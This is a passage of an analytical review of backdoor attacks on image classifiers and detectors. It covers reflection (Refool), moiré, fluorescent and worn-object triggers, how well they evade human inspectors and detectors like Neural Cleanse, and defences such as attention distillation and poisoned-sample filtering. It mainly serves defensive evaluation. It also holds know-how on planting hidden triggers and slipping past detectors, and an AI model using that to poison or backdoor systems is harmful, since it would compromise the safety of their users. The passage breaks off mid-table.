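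Both teams also had their own attack to promote, and these attacks came out best. Neither team necessarily cheated, since researchers who believe that people overlook small distortions would naturally build a trigger out of them. But BppAttack's fooling rate was only 21.4% when the harness study tested it as a rival method, compared with 49.4% in the paper that introduced it. WaNet's results differed less, at 35.4% in the harness study and 28.0% in its inventors' own test.

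The harness study used photographs of dogs in a dataset with 224×224-pixel images, so the larger pictures may explain part of BppAttack's drop. Blended and striped triggers were also easier to spot: people misjudged 1.9% of the pictures in the blended set, down from about 5% in the road-sign tests, and 1.1% in the striped (SIG) set, down from more than 2%. The study didn't include Refool, but a blended image is the trigger most like it. These figures don't suggest that a larger picture would hide a reflection from someone looking for it. But the participants and the subjects of the photographs also differed, so the effect of size alone is unknown.

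More recent work has raised the standard for what counts as invisible. The 2026 paper *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* showed 20 people groups of five images and asked them to pick the one with a trigger, after describing typical triggers to them. The test used 200 groups from each dataset, with both small and larger photographs. Participants did no better than guessing, which gives the wrong answer 80% of the time. They had to choose exactly one image per group, which avoids the problem of false alarms. The test covered only the paper's own trigger, but people apparently couldn't find it even when forewarned, while people in the earlier tests found almost every reflection.

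### Would people recognise a fake reflection?

An inspector who notices a reflection might still accept it as real. Refool's images contain physical mistakes that could reveal the reflections as fake, such as reflections that are as strong over bright areas as over dark ones. Research on doctored photographs suggests that most people wouldn't notice such mistakes.

In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven experiments on whether people can use such errors to tell manipulated scenes from authentic ones. People did better when the manipulation was larger, but their detection rates were poor overall. One explanation the team offers is that people rarely take in the details that would reveal the manipulation.

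*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* summarises an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo that used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. People identified the tampering almost every time when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two light positions on the same side of the room.

These experiments have the advantage that they weren't designed to promote a backdoor attack. They also fit the idea that a reflection can be visible without being suspicious. But they concern errors in how a scene is put together, and a second photograph laid over a whole picture may be easier to recognise as fake, because a viewer can find a cat over a road sign odd without knowing any optics.

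### Attention maps

As further evidence, Liu and colleagues show Grad-CAM saliency maps for two pictures, a face from PubFig and a road sign from GTSRB. With CL and SIG, the highlighted area moved off the subject or broke up into stripes. With Refool it moved only slightly, which they take as another sign of stealth.

This is much weaker evidence than the human tests. Two examples are too few to show how often the maps stay in place, and neither example has a plain patch. A map that stays on the sign also doesn't prove that the network is using the sign. The reflection covers the same area, so the network can rely entirely on the reflection and still produce a map that looks normal.

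The comparison points to a difference between local triggers and those that cover the whole image. Nguyen and Tran note that a small patch can show up as a bright spot on such a map, while their warped images produce maps like those of a clean network. This advantage comes from covering the whole image and has little to do with looking natural, since the colour changes in BppAttack have the same effect. It matters only when someone has the trained model and runs it on a triggered image, because a person looking through the training photographs never sees these maps.

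### Who might miss a reflection

The claim that reflections are harder to see than patches is most plausible for someone who doesn't know about the attack, such as a contractor who checks thousands of labels a day. The contractor would probably accept a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a faint reflection, or a striped shirt with moiré. A coloured square would look stranger, particularly the second or third time. This is a reasonable guess, but the published tests all involve people who knew what they were looking for.

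Reflections are no harder to spot than patches for a forewarned inspector looking at one image at a time. The inspector catches nearly all of them, and their only advantage over patches is that more clean images get flagged by mistake. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 18 of the 2,028 images in the CTSRD training set contained reflections. If inspectors performed as they did in Nguyen and Tran's test, they would flag nearly all 18 along with about 263 clean images. With patches, they would flag about 16 poisoned images and 123 clean ones, so reflections would roughly double the number of images that need a second look.

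An inspector could get around this by counting the flagged images in each class. The attacker puts all the reflections into the target class, which has about 92 images in CTSRD. At the same error rates, inspectors would flag about 27 of those images, or 30%, compared with 13% in the other classes. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but an unpoisoned dataset could also have more reflections in some classes, for example if the photographer took all the pictures of one sign from inside a car.

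## Can automatic defences detect or remove them?

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known programs for detecting backdoors, missed the reflection backdoor on all five datasets. Removing the backdoor has proved easier than detecting it. Later methods cut the attack success rate from above 95% to about 3% by retraining the model on a small set of clean images, without knowing what the trigger looked like. It is harder to judge how well defences work against moiré backdoors, because hardly anyone seems to have published tests of them.

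### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses some clean images to check a trained model for backdoors. Making a network without a backdoor classify any road sign as a speed-limit sign would require changing a large part of the image, but a small yellow square is enough if the network has a backdoor triggered by one. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

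For a candidate class $t$, the search looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_j |m_j|.$$

The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there. The first term is the penalty when the network $f$ gives any answer other than $t$, the second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program then compares the mask sizes $s$ of all the classes:

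$$\text{anomaly index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a class's mask size from the median. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose the median mask covers 1,500 pixels and the MAD is 200. A class that needs only a three-by-three patch has an index of (1,500 − 9)/(1.4826 × 200), or about 5, so the program flags it.

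### Why a reflection escapes it

As Nguyen and Tran note, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a patch. To imitate a reflection at 20% strength in a 224-by-224 image, the mask would need a value of 0.2 at each of the 50,176 pixels, a total of about 10,000. In the example above, the search can find a smaller mask by drawing part of a speed-limit sign, as it would for a clean network. If that takes 1,300 pixels, the index is 0.7 and the model passes.

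Triggers that vary between images can also defeat a search for a single pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes a trigger that changes from image to image, so that no single small pattern can activate the backdoor on all inputs. In Refool, by contrast, a good reflection works on many images, because the attack ranks reflections by how many different images each one sends to the target class. A single pattern that would expose the backdoor therefore probably exists, and Neural Cleanse misses it because the pattern covers too much of the image.

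*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) measured how much several detectors depend on a fixed trigger. The test used German road signs and triggers generated separately for each image, so the figures don't apply directly to reflections.

| Detector | What it examines | Fixed triggers found | Varying triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | patch size needed for each class | 97.1% | 18.6% |
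| SCAn | the network's internal features, class by class | 95.9% | 44.2% |
| STRIP | one input, with other images laid over it | 86.7% | 23.0% |
| SentiNet | one input, for a small region that decides the answer | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Beatrix | correlations between internal features, class by class | 97.7% | 95.3% |

When the trigger varied between images, Neural Cleanse found 8 of the 43 infected classes and raised 78 false alarms. Beatrix, the paper's own method, did much better. It records which of the network's features tend to be active together on clean images of a class, then looks for images whose combinations don't match. This doesn't require the trigger to be small or to look the same each time. The defender needs the model and some clean images of each class. The main tests used 30 per class, but 8 were enough to identify the infected class.

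Newer detectors that search for the trigger have a similar weakness. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested one called DeBackdoor on road-sign models with WaNet's warping trigger, which also covers the whole image. The search gave high scores to several classes, and the target class stood out even less when the attacker deliberately weakened the backdoor. The paper concludes that such methods measure how strong and distinct the recovered trigger is, not whether a backdoor exists.

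### Fine-tuning and pruning

A defender can also try to repair the model without first proving that it has a backdoor. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on clean images. These images don't directly train the network to ignore the trigger, but fine-tuning changes its weights and may overwrite connections that only the trigger activates.

Liu and colleagues held back 10% of the clean GTSRB training images and fine-tuned backdoored models on them to try to remove the backdoors. CL's success rate fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass over the images, and SIG's fell from 73.0% to 25% after four. The success rate of Refool, the reflection attack, was still above 60% after 15. They argue that reflections are a natural and fundamental kind of feature, which clean images can't easily erase.

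How they fine-tuned probably matters more. They froze all the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, at a low learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Filters that respond to reflections would sit in the frozen layers, so fine-tuning could change how the network used them but not the filters themselves. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) started fine-tuning at a learning rate a thousand times higher and used random cropping, flipping and masking. With only 5% of the training data, this cut Refool's success on GTSRB from 95.16% to 14.38%. The networks also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap, but the result makes it hard to argue that reflections inherently resist fine-tuning.

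Pruning has done less well. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the network and removes neurons that seldom respond to them, in the hope that these neurons serve the trigger. It then fine-tunes what is left. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the neurons in the pruned layer, CL's success rate fell from 76% to 8.3%. SIG's fell from 73% to 16.5% at 50%, but Refool's stayed much higher until they had removed 80%. This may be because the network recognises reflections with the same neurons it uses for ordinary edges and bright areas, which also respond to clean images. In the later experiments, Refool's success rate was still 63.49% after fine-pruning, although the older BadNets patch's was even higher, at 99.73%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that their small network had too few neurons in its last convolutional layer to keep the backdoor separate from its normal work.

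### Cleaning the pictures

Denoising programs have little effect on a reflection. In the results below, from the supplement by Liu and colleagues, the first four treatments alter the test images, while mixup changes how the network trains.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.67% | 86.30% |
| Image quilting (rebuilding the picture from small pieces of others) | 89.09% | 11.35% |
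| Total variation denoising (smoothing) | 89.84% | 85.43% |
| JPEG compression | 90.98% | 86.57% |
| Pixel quantization (fewer brightness levels) | 91.01% | 86.30% |
| Mixup | 87.08% | 87.79% |

The supplement labels this table CTSRD, but the untreated figures are exactly those of GTSRB, so the label is probably a mistake.

Most of these treatments were designed to remove fine, carefully computed noise, but a reflection consists largely of bigger shapes. The quilting result may be weak evidence about the backdoor, because a network that gets only 11.35% of clean signs right might be assigning nearly every picture to the same class. If that were the target class, the success rate would be high with or without reflections.

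Mixup lowered the attack's success rate by less than five points when Liu and colleagues used it to retrain on the poisoned data. The method averages two training images and trains the network to predict a matching mixture of their labels. The small effect is surprising because the averaged images look rather like reflections, and one would expect training on them to teach the network that a faint second picture doesn't determine the label.

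An appendix to *Neural Attention Distillation* reports a far better result, a drop from 95.16% to 8.76%. The defender used mixup while fine-tuning on clean images, which could explain the difference. But the paper also gives 8.76% for another defence, mode connectivity repair, and the two clean accuracies differ by exactly one point (77.84% and 78.84%). Someone may have copied the wrong row, so mixup needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

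### Removing the reflection

Software already exists to remove reflections from photographs. It estimates which parts of an image belong to the scene and which to the reflection, then discards the reflection. Liu and colleagues applied such a program to the poisoned training data and retrained the networks.

| Dataset and network | Success before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 91.67% | 85.01% |
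| BelgiumTSC, ResNet-34 | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| CTSRD, ResNet-34 | 91.70% | 83.09% |
| PubFig, ResNet-34 | 81.30% | 68.42% |
| ImageNet sample, ResNet-34 | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet sample, DenseNet-121 | 75.16% | 28.07% |

On road signs and faces, removing the reflections hardly helped. A faint remnant of each reflection may have been enough for the network to learn from. The experiment may also be flawed, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the team ran the removal program only on the poisoned images. If so, any blur or colour shift the program introduced would have marked those images and could have become part of the trigger. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned would have to treat the whole training set, so every class would carry the same marks.

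The drop on ImageNet is much larger, though 36.93% is still over four times the chance rate for 12 classes. Liu and colleagues suspect that natural noise in ImageNet photographs weakens every trigger. Reflection removers may also work better on everyday photographs than on tightly cropped signs and faces. The team suggests that an attacker could respond with stronger reflections, but those would be easier to see.

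Removal weakened CL and SIG more, leaving them with attack success rates between 1% and 32% across the six tests. The comparison favours Refool, because the defender knew SIG's exact stripes and subtracted them, but knew only that Refool's trigger was some kind of reflection. Reflection removal has also improved since 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a newer program.

### Copying the attention of a cleaner model

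Neural attention distillation (NAD) is the most effective repair method tested against Refool on road signs. The defender needs the model and a small set of clean images, and the repair takes two steps.

1. Make a copy of the backdoored network and fine-tune it on the clean images. This copy, the teacher, still has some of the backdoor left.
2. Fine-tune the original network, the student, on the same images, while also pushing its attention maps towards the teacher's.

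An attention map shows where in the picture a layer of the network is most active. A layer produces many channels, each of which responds to a different feature, and the map combines them by adding up their squares:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2.$$

Here $F_i$ is the activity of channel $i$ and $C$ is the number of channels. The student then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|} \right\|,$$

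where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and $l$ runs over the chosen layers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the student has to imitate the teacher. Because the map adds up all the channels, those that serve the backdoor get some correction even if clean images barely activate them.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended this method in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*. Their version, ARGD, also makes the student copy how the attention maps of different layers relate to one another. They tested it against Refool on CIFAR-10, while the earlier team had used GTSRB. Both teams gave the defender 5% of the training data.

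| Defence | Refool on GTSRB | Refool on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.16% | 100.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.38% | 5.96% |
| Fine-pruning | 63.49% | not reported |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.76% | 8.94% |
| NAD | 3.18% | 4.02% |
| ARGD | not reported | 3.12% |

Mode connectivity repair uses clean images to train a curve of models between two versions of the network, then picks a cleaner model from that curve. NAD lowered clean accuracy by 1.65 points on GTSRB, and ARGD lowered it by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10, losses that most owners would accept.

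The gap between the two best methods on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter. After ARGD, the network still misclassifies about 18% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 2% of the answers even without a backdoor. A success rate of 3% or 4% is therefore close to the lowest any repair could achieve.

These results are better evidence than Refool's own defence tests, since two teams found much the same thing. The teams aren't all independent of the attack, though, because Xingjun Ma is an author of both Refool and NAD. The remaining doubts are about the conditions:

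- **The amount of clean data.** With 1% of the training data, NAD left an average success rate of 35.93% over six attacks. With 20%, it brought the rate close to zero.
- **The setting of $\beta$.** Li, Lyu and colleagues chose a different value for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Their practical advice is to raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.
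- **The share of poisoned images.** The GTSRB test used an injection rate of 8%, compared with 3.16% in Refool's main experiment.

A lower injection rate may make a backdoor harder to remove. In tests of other attacks, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and related methods, including NAD, left more of the backdoor at medium injection rates than at high ones. Before the repair, a network with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% at 10% poisoning. At 5%, the network had almost nothing left to learn from those images, so fine-tuning changed its weights less. Refool at its original injection rate might therefore survive NAD better than the table suggests.

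*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared many defences against eight attacks and found that the blended trigger, the standard attack most similar to a reflection, was one of the two hardest to remove. Even when a defence lowers an attack's success rate, the backdoor may remain. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that backdoors generally persist in repaired models, where the original trigger seldom activates them but a modified one can.

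### Catching poisoned images during training

A company that trains its own model can try to stop the backdoor from forming. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, noticed that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, because a trigger is simpler than a dog or a road sign. Their method, ABL, has an early stage in which it replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ of each image with

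$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

In its first stage, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5 and raises it when it falls below. Clean images stay around this threshold, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label, while the trigger brings the loss of many poisoned images well below it. ABL sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the later stage, it trains normally on the rest and trains the network to get the isolated images wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

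ABL needs no clean data, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would catch Refool, which isn't among the ten attacks in the ABL paper. Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the clean-label attack CL, and ABL isolated 500 images. None was poisoned, though a random draw would have contained about 25 poisoned images. CL's noise makes pictures hard to recognise, so the network presumably learned them late. Reflections may have a similar effect. At an injection rate of 10%, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, but in CIFAR-10 that rate means poisoning the entire target class.

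Xia, Hong and Wang (2024), in *CBPF*, did include Refool among their six attacks. Their filter, which also needs the training set but no clean data, plants a harmless backdoor of its own:

1. Train a network for about five passes and measure, for each image, the gap between its two highest outputs. On CIFAR-10, treat the 3% of images with the largest gaps as poisoned and the 1% with the smallest as clean.
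2. Add a new trigger, chosen by the defender, to both groups. Give the suspected images one new label and the clean images another, then train on the modified dataset.
3. Add the defender's trigger to every training image. The network should give the first new label to images that also contain the attacker's trigger and the second to all the others.
4. Throw out the images in the first group and train a fresh network on the rest.

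The third step works because the network has learned to respond differently to the two triggers together than to the defender's trigger alone. On CIFAR-10 the filter had an average success rate of 99.91% over the six attacks, so its rate for Refool was at least about 99.4%, even if the other five reached 100%.

The test conditions favoured the filter, however. In the clean-label attacks, the attackers poisoned 7% of the dataset, which is 3,500 of the 5,000 images in the target class. If they had poisoned a fifth of the class, as in Refool's main experiment, there would have been only 1,000 poisoned images. The filter's first step picks out 1,500 images as poisoned, so at least a third of them would have been clean. A defender could pick out fewer, but wouldn't know how many images were poisoned.

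Few other recent defences seem to have faced reflections. *REFINE* (2025), for example, tests its defence against seven attacks and leaves Refool out.

### Moiré

There is little evidence on how these methods perform against moiré backdoors. The poster for MBA, an attack that hides pedestrians from a detector, lists no defence test. Neural Cleanse in its usual form wouldn't fit that attack well, because it looks for a change that moves images into a class, while MBA makes a detector report nothing.

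A defence that looks for a shortcut to a class would also find nothing in Fang and Choromanska's X-ray models, because their trigger moves the saliency map and is meant to leave the diagnosis unchanged. Checking such a model would require testing its saliency maps. A hospital could run the same X-ray twice, as the original file and as a phone photograph of the screen, and see whether the highlighted area jumps. A clean model's map might also shift a little, so the hospital would need a trusted model for comparison.

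Nobody seems to have tried moiré removal against a backdoor. The closest evidence comes from Niu and colleagues, whose test-time attack still worked almost every time after moiré removal. That attack also contains calculated noise, which may have survived the removal of the moiré bands. Removal might work better against a backdoor that depends on the bands alone, or it might leave enough of them to trigger the backdoor, as probably happened with reflections on road signs.

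### What a defender can do at each stage

**Before training,** someone with only the images and labels could automate the class-by-class count of reflections by running a reflection remover over the whole set, recording how much it takes out of each picture, and comparing the classes. As far as the evidence here shows, nobody has tested this method, or frequency-based detectors on either trigger. Those detectors measure how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A reflection is itself a photograph, so its mix of slow and rapid changes should look ordinary. Moiré bands would produce a clear peak, but so would harmless patterns such as a striped shirt.

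**During training,** the filter from *CBPF* has the best reported result. The owner could also add artificial reflections to images from other classes, keeping their correct labels, so that a reflection no longer predicts the target class. In Refool's version of GTSRB, about 4,000 images belong to other classes. Adding reflections to a tenth of them would give about 400 counterexamples to the attacker's 151 images, so only about 27% of the images with artificial reflections would have the target label. The network might still learn to tell the attacker's reflections from the owner's, so this defence would need testing too.

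For a finished model, NAD or ARGD is a sensible choice if the owner can change the weights and has clean images. Five percent of Refool's GTSRB training set is about 240 pictures, which a small team could photograph itself, but for CIFAR-10 it is 2,500. The owner can also test for this backdoor by laying random photographs faintly over clean images. A clean network's mistakes should spread over several classes, while a network backdoored with Refool might assign many of the pictures to one class. The test could miss a backdoor that responds only to a narrow set of reflections.

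**When images arrive,** a customer who can't inspect or change the model has fewer options. STRIP suits reflections poorly because it lays other images over the input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. In a model with a reflection backdoor, those overlays could act as triggers and make clean images look suspicious. The customer could instead send each image twice, before and after removing reflections or moiré, and have a person look at it if the answers differ. This would probably miss many attacks on road signs, because reflection removal worked poorly on them.

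## Do they work in front of a real camera, and what would a bystander see?

Backdoors that respond to sunglasses, bandanas or stickers work well in front of a camera. Nobody seems to have published a test of a reflection backdoor with real glass. Wei and colleagues tried MBA, a moiré backdoor, on real clothing, but the abstract and poster give no success rate. A bystander would see a worn object and might see a reflection, but couldn't see moiré bands, because they form inside the camera.

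### Files and light

A digital trigger is a change to an image file, which the attacker has to make after the camera takes the picture and before the model receives it. That is easy for someone uploading their own photo to a website, but much harder if a car's camera feeds its computer directly. A physical trigger is something in front of the lens, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the file.

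In Refool's reported tests, Liu and colleagues used software to add reflections to both the training and test images. Liu, Wang and colleagues did the same in their attack on driving assistants, and deliberately used the same front-view trigger in training and testing. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that Refool's reflections come from image editing and that whether the attack works in real settings still needs to be investigated. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists Refool as infeasible for real-world deployment. That may be too strong, since real reflections can fool a network under the right conditions.

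### What real glass would require

The closest experiment isn't a backdoor attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that uses a sheet of glass to make a reflected figure appear among the actors. They put a pane between a camera and a face so that the glass reflected a second person's face from a bright screen. The camera then records

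$$I = (1-R)\,I_{face} + R\,I_{screen},$$

where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their setup. They report high rates of impersonation against five open-source face-recognition models, none of which had a backdoor. A real reflection can therefore carry enough detail to change a network's answer.

The conditions were favourable, though, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka photographed faces on a laptop screen less than a metre from the camera, so both faces were flat, still and carefully aligned. A reflection backdoor wouldn't need such careful alignment if the network responds to reflections anywhere in the picture. It would still need glass in the right place and something suitable for it to reflect.

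Brightness is another obstacle. In the earlier example of a sharp reflection, Refool's software raised a background pixel from 120 to 160. By the same approximate conversion from pixel values to light, a real reflection would have to add about 88% as much light as the background sends through the glass. If the pane reflects 9%, the reflected object must be about nine times as bright as the background. Even a hard-to-notice increase to 130 requires an object twice as bright as the background. A sunlit wall reflected over a shaded sign could be that bright, but a wall in the same light as the sign could not.

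The attacker also has little control over most of the glass that cameras look through. A windscreen mainly reflects the dashboard into a camera mounted behind it, so someone at the roadside can't easily choose the reflection. An attacker could bring their own glass to a face-recognition terminal, but people nearby might wonder what it was for.

### When the trigger looks different from training

A network learns a trigger as it appears in the training images, and may not respond if the trigger's position or appearance changes. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey 3×3 patch that always appeared in the same place. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the patch in that place, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. Three pixels are about 9% of the width of these images,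 and a road sign can easily move that far across the frame as a car approaches. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while lightening them made little difference.

This weakness gives defenders a simple countermeasure. Mirroring every image before classifying it cut the patch's success rate to about 1%. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding it at random cut the rate to below 2%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly three to four points. Attackers can adapt by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. When Li, Zhai and colleagues did this, the patch succeeded 100% of the time despite these defences. They also printed a few pictures containing the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The backdoor trained on varied images worked on all of them, while the ordinary one failed.

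The gap was just as large with a trigger on a real face. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), Xue, He and colleagues used a black square on the attacker's forehead to fool a face-recognition network. The attack succeeded 91% of the time on average in good conditions, but only 5% of the time with difficult lighting, distances and angles. When the team randomly varied the angle, distance, rotation, brightness and noise of the poisoned training images, the success rate in difficult conditions rose to 82%. Each average covers 20 photographs for each of five target people, so the figures are rough, but the rise from 5% to 82% is unlikely to be chance.

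The forehead experiment applied new random changes in every round of training, which requires control of the training process. An attacker who can only supply data could submit many altered copies instead, but would have to poison more images or accept less variety.

### Objects that people wear

Real objects vary in appearance even without digital editing, because people photograph them from different angles and in different light. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects on their faces, heads or ears. They then trained three face-recognition networks on data in which a quarter of the photographs were poisoned and given false labels.

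| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

These are attack success rates. Networks without a backdoor scored 10%, as expected with ten people if the test includes pictures of the target person. The 25% injection rate is far higher than Refool's, which never exceeded 3.27% in the main experiments.

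Earrings were the least effective trigger because face-recognition networks rely most on the middle of the face. Earrings moved onto the face with editing software worked 99% of the time, while moving sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. A reflection that covers the whole picture would presumably avoid this problem.

Xue, He and colleagues object that these photographs show people facing the camera at a suitable distance, with the object in the same position in training and testing. The high scores therefore don't show how well a bandana works on someone walking past a security camera. Wenger and colleagues also tested blurred, compressed and noisy versions of the test photographs, and the larger objects in particular kept working as triggers, but those changes don't alter the viewing angle.

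The most useful result for judging Refool comes from a different test, in which Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs, trained networks on the edited images, and then tested the networks on people wearing the real things. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* describes a similar result for a lane-detection program, where real traffic cones set off a backdoor planted with digitally altered images. So an attacker doesn't always need physical triggers in the training data.

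### Would varied reflections cope better?

Refool should be less affected by mismatch than a fixed patch, because its reflections vary and Liu and colleagues randomly cropped and rotated most of their training sets. A network trained this way can't rely on specific pixels in one corner, and mirroring the input probably wouldn't remove the trigger. This is an inference from the experiments with patches and worn objects, since nobody seems to have tested Refool's networks on real reflections.

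All 200 reflections, however, pass through the same software, which brightens dark and light areas equally, unlike real glass. If the network has learned to recognise this even brightening, adding more pictures made by the same software won't prepare it for real glass. Pasted sunglasses have less of this problem because a cut-out photograph of sunglasses already looks much like sunglasses. The content of the reflection may also matter, as it did with the driving assistants.

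A fairly simple experiment could test whether Refool's backdoor responds to real reflections as well as to those added in software. Someone could train a network with Refool, photograph signs through a pane of glass, and compare the network's predictions on those photographs with a clean network's. If the backdoored network chose the target class much more often, the trigger would have worked with real reflections.

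The same problem is harder for moiré triggers because their bands change so much when the wearer moves. The published summaries of MBA don't show how much of that variation Wei and colleagues covered in training.

### Marks that appear under ultraviolet light

Recent physical attacks are meant to solve a different problem, which is that a sticker on a road sign stays there for anyone to find. Fluorescent ink is transparent in ordinary light but absorbs ultraviolet light, which people can't see, and emits visible light. A mark made with this ink therefore stays hidden until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, and disappears again when the lamp goes off.

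Two papers use this principle. In *FIGhost*, the attacker trains an object detector or vision-language model and uploads it for others to use. The trigger looks like graffiti. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses irregular polygons to attack networks that classify signs, and its attacker can only poison the training data. The two teams have no authors in common, and each presents its attack as the first of its kind.

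Yuan and colleagues tested three goals: hiding a sign, making a blank sign look like a valid one, and making the model misread a sign. They took 104 photographs of activated triggers from five metres away. Across two detectors, two vision-language models and two training datasets, the attacks succeeded in 98 to 104 of the photographs (94.23% to 100%). Success dropped significantly when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign.

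*FRBAT* reports a shorter range:

| Distance | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| 3 m | mark not clearly visible | 90–100% |
| 4 m | mark not clearly visible | 50–100% |

The ranges cover viewing angles of up to 25 degrees to either side. Every figure is a multiple of ten, so each may come from as few as ten trials. Daylight is the main obstacle because it overpowers the glow. The longer range in *FIGhost* may be partly due to its lighting, which the team kept at 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. Direct sunlight can be dozens of times brighter.

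Common defences did poorly against *FRBAT*. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets. Neural attention distillation, which had cut Refool's success rate to about 3% on German road signs, left *FRBAT*'s at 89% or higher. FT-SAM cut it to 0.52% on German signs but left it at 93.86% on Belgian ones. *FRBAT* puts local patches on training images and gives those images false labels, so checking the labels would still be a sensible first step where the owner has the data.

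### What a bystander sees

These triggers expose the attacker at different times. The table shows what a bystander could see and the strongest relevant result with a real camera.

| Trigger | Before the attack | During the attack | Result with a real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses or bandana | nothing | an ordinary accessory | 94–100% success (Wenger and colleagues) |
| Sticker on a sign | the sticker | the sticker | one photographed stop sign misread (Gu and colleagues) |
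| Fluorescent mark | an apparently clean sign | a glowing mark, perhaps a lamp | 94–100% success at 5 m (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Reflection | the glass | a reflection, from some positions | none found for a backdoor |
| Moiré clothing | fine stripes or texture | the same stripes, without the bands | evasion reported without a rate (Wei and colleagues) |

Worn objects are easy to see, but many aren't suspicious. Nobody is likely to question sunglasses outdoors, while white tape or coloured dots on a face would attract attention.

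The reflection a bystander sees in glass depends on where they stand. Someone beside the camera might see roughly what it records, while someone across the room sees only the pane and a lit screen. Fitzsimmons and Czajka write that, to a human observer, the attacker looks relatively normal, blurry or obscured by a reflection. They used no living subjects, so this description doesn't come from a test with observers.

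Someone standing next to the camera sees only fabric, not the moiré bands, though a guard watching the video feed could see them. If it works, moiré is the stealthiest of these triggers at the scene. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* mentions a similar trigger that uses light to produce stripes in the camera's images.

*Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023) uses a camera's fingerprint as the trigger, meaning the faint traces that a particular camera leaves in its pictures. Images from one chosen camera set off the backdoor, while the model classifies images from other cameras correctly. The team tested this on 21,500 phone photographs and reports success comparable to that of classical attacks. A bystander would see nothing unusual, but the attacker has to get the victim's system to accept pictures from the right camera.

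### Setting off the backdoor by accident

An attacker who uses a common effect as a trigger can't control when it occurs. If ordinary reflections activate the backdoor, the model will make the same mistake each time, even when no attacker is present. If Refool responded to every reflection, as Liu and colleagues write, any photograph through a shop window could expose the attack.

The measured rates come from tests with objects people wear. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor meant to work for one person wearing one object. They tested it on other people wearing the same object and on the intended person wearing similar objects.

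| Trigger | Intended use | Other people with the trigger | Intended person with a similar object |
|---|---|---|---|
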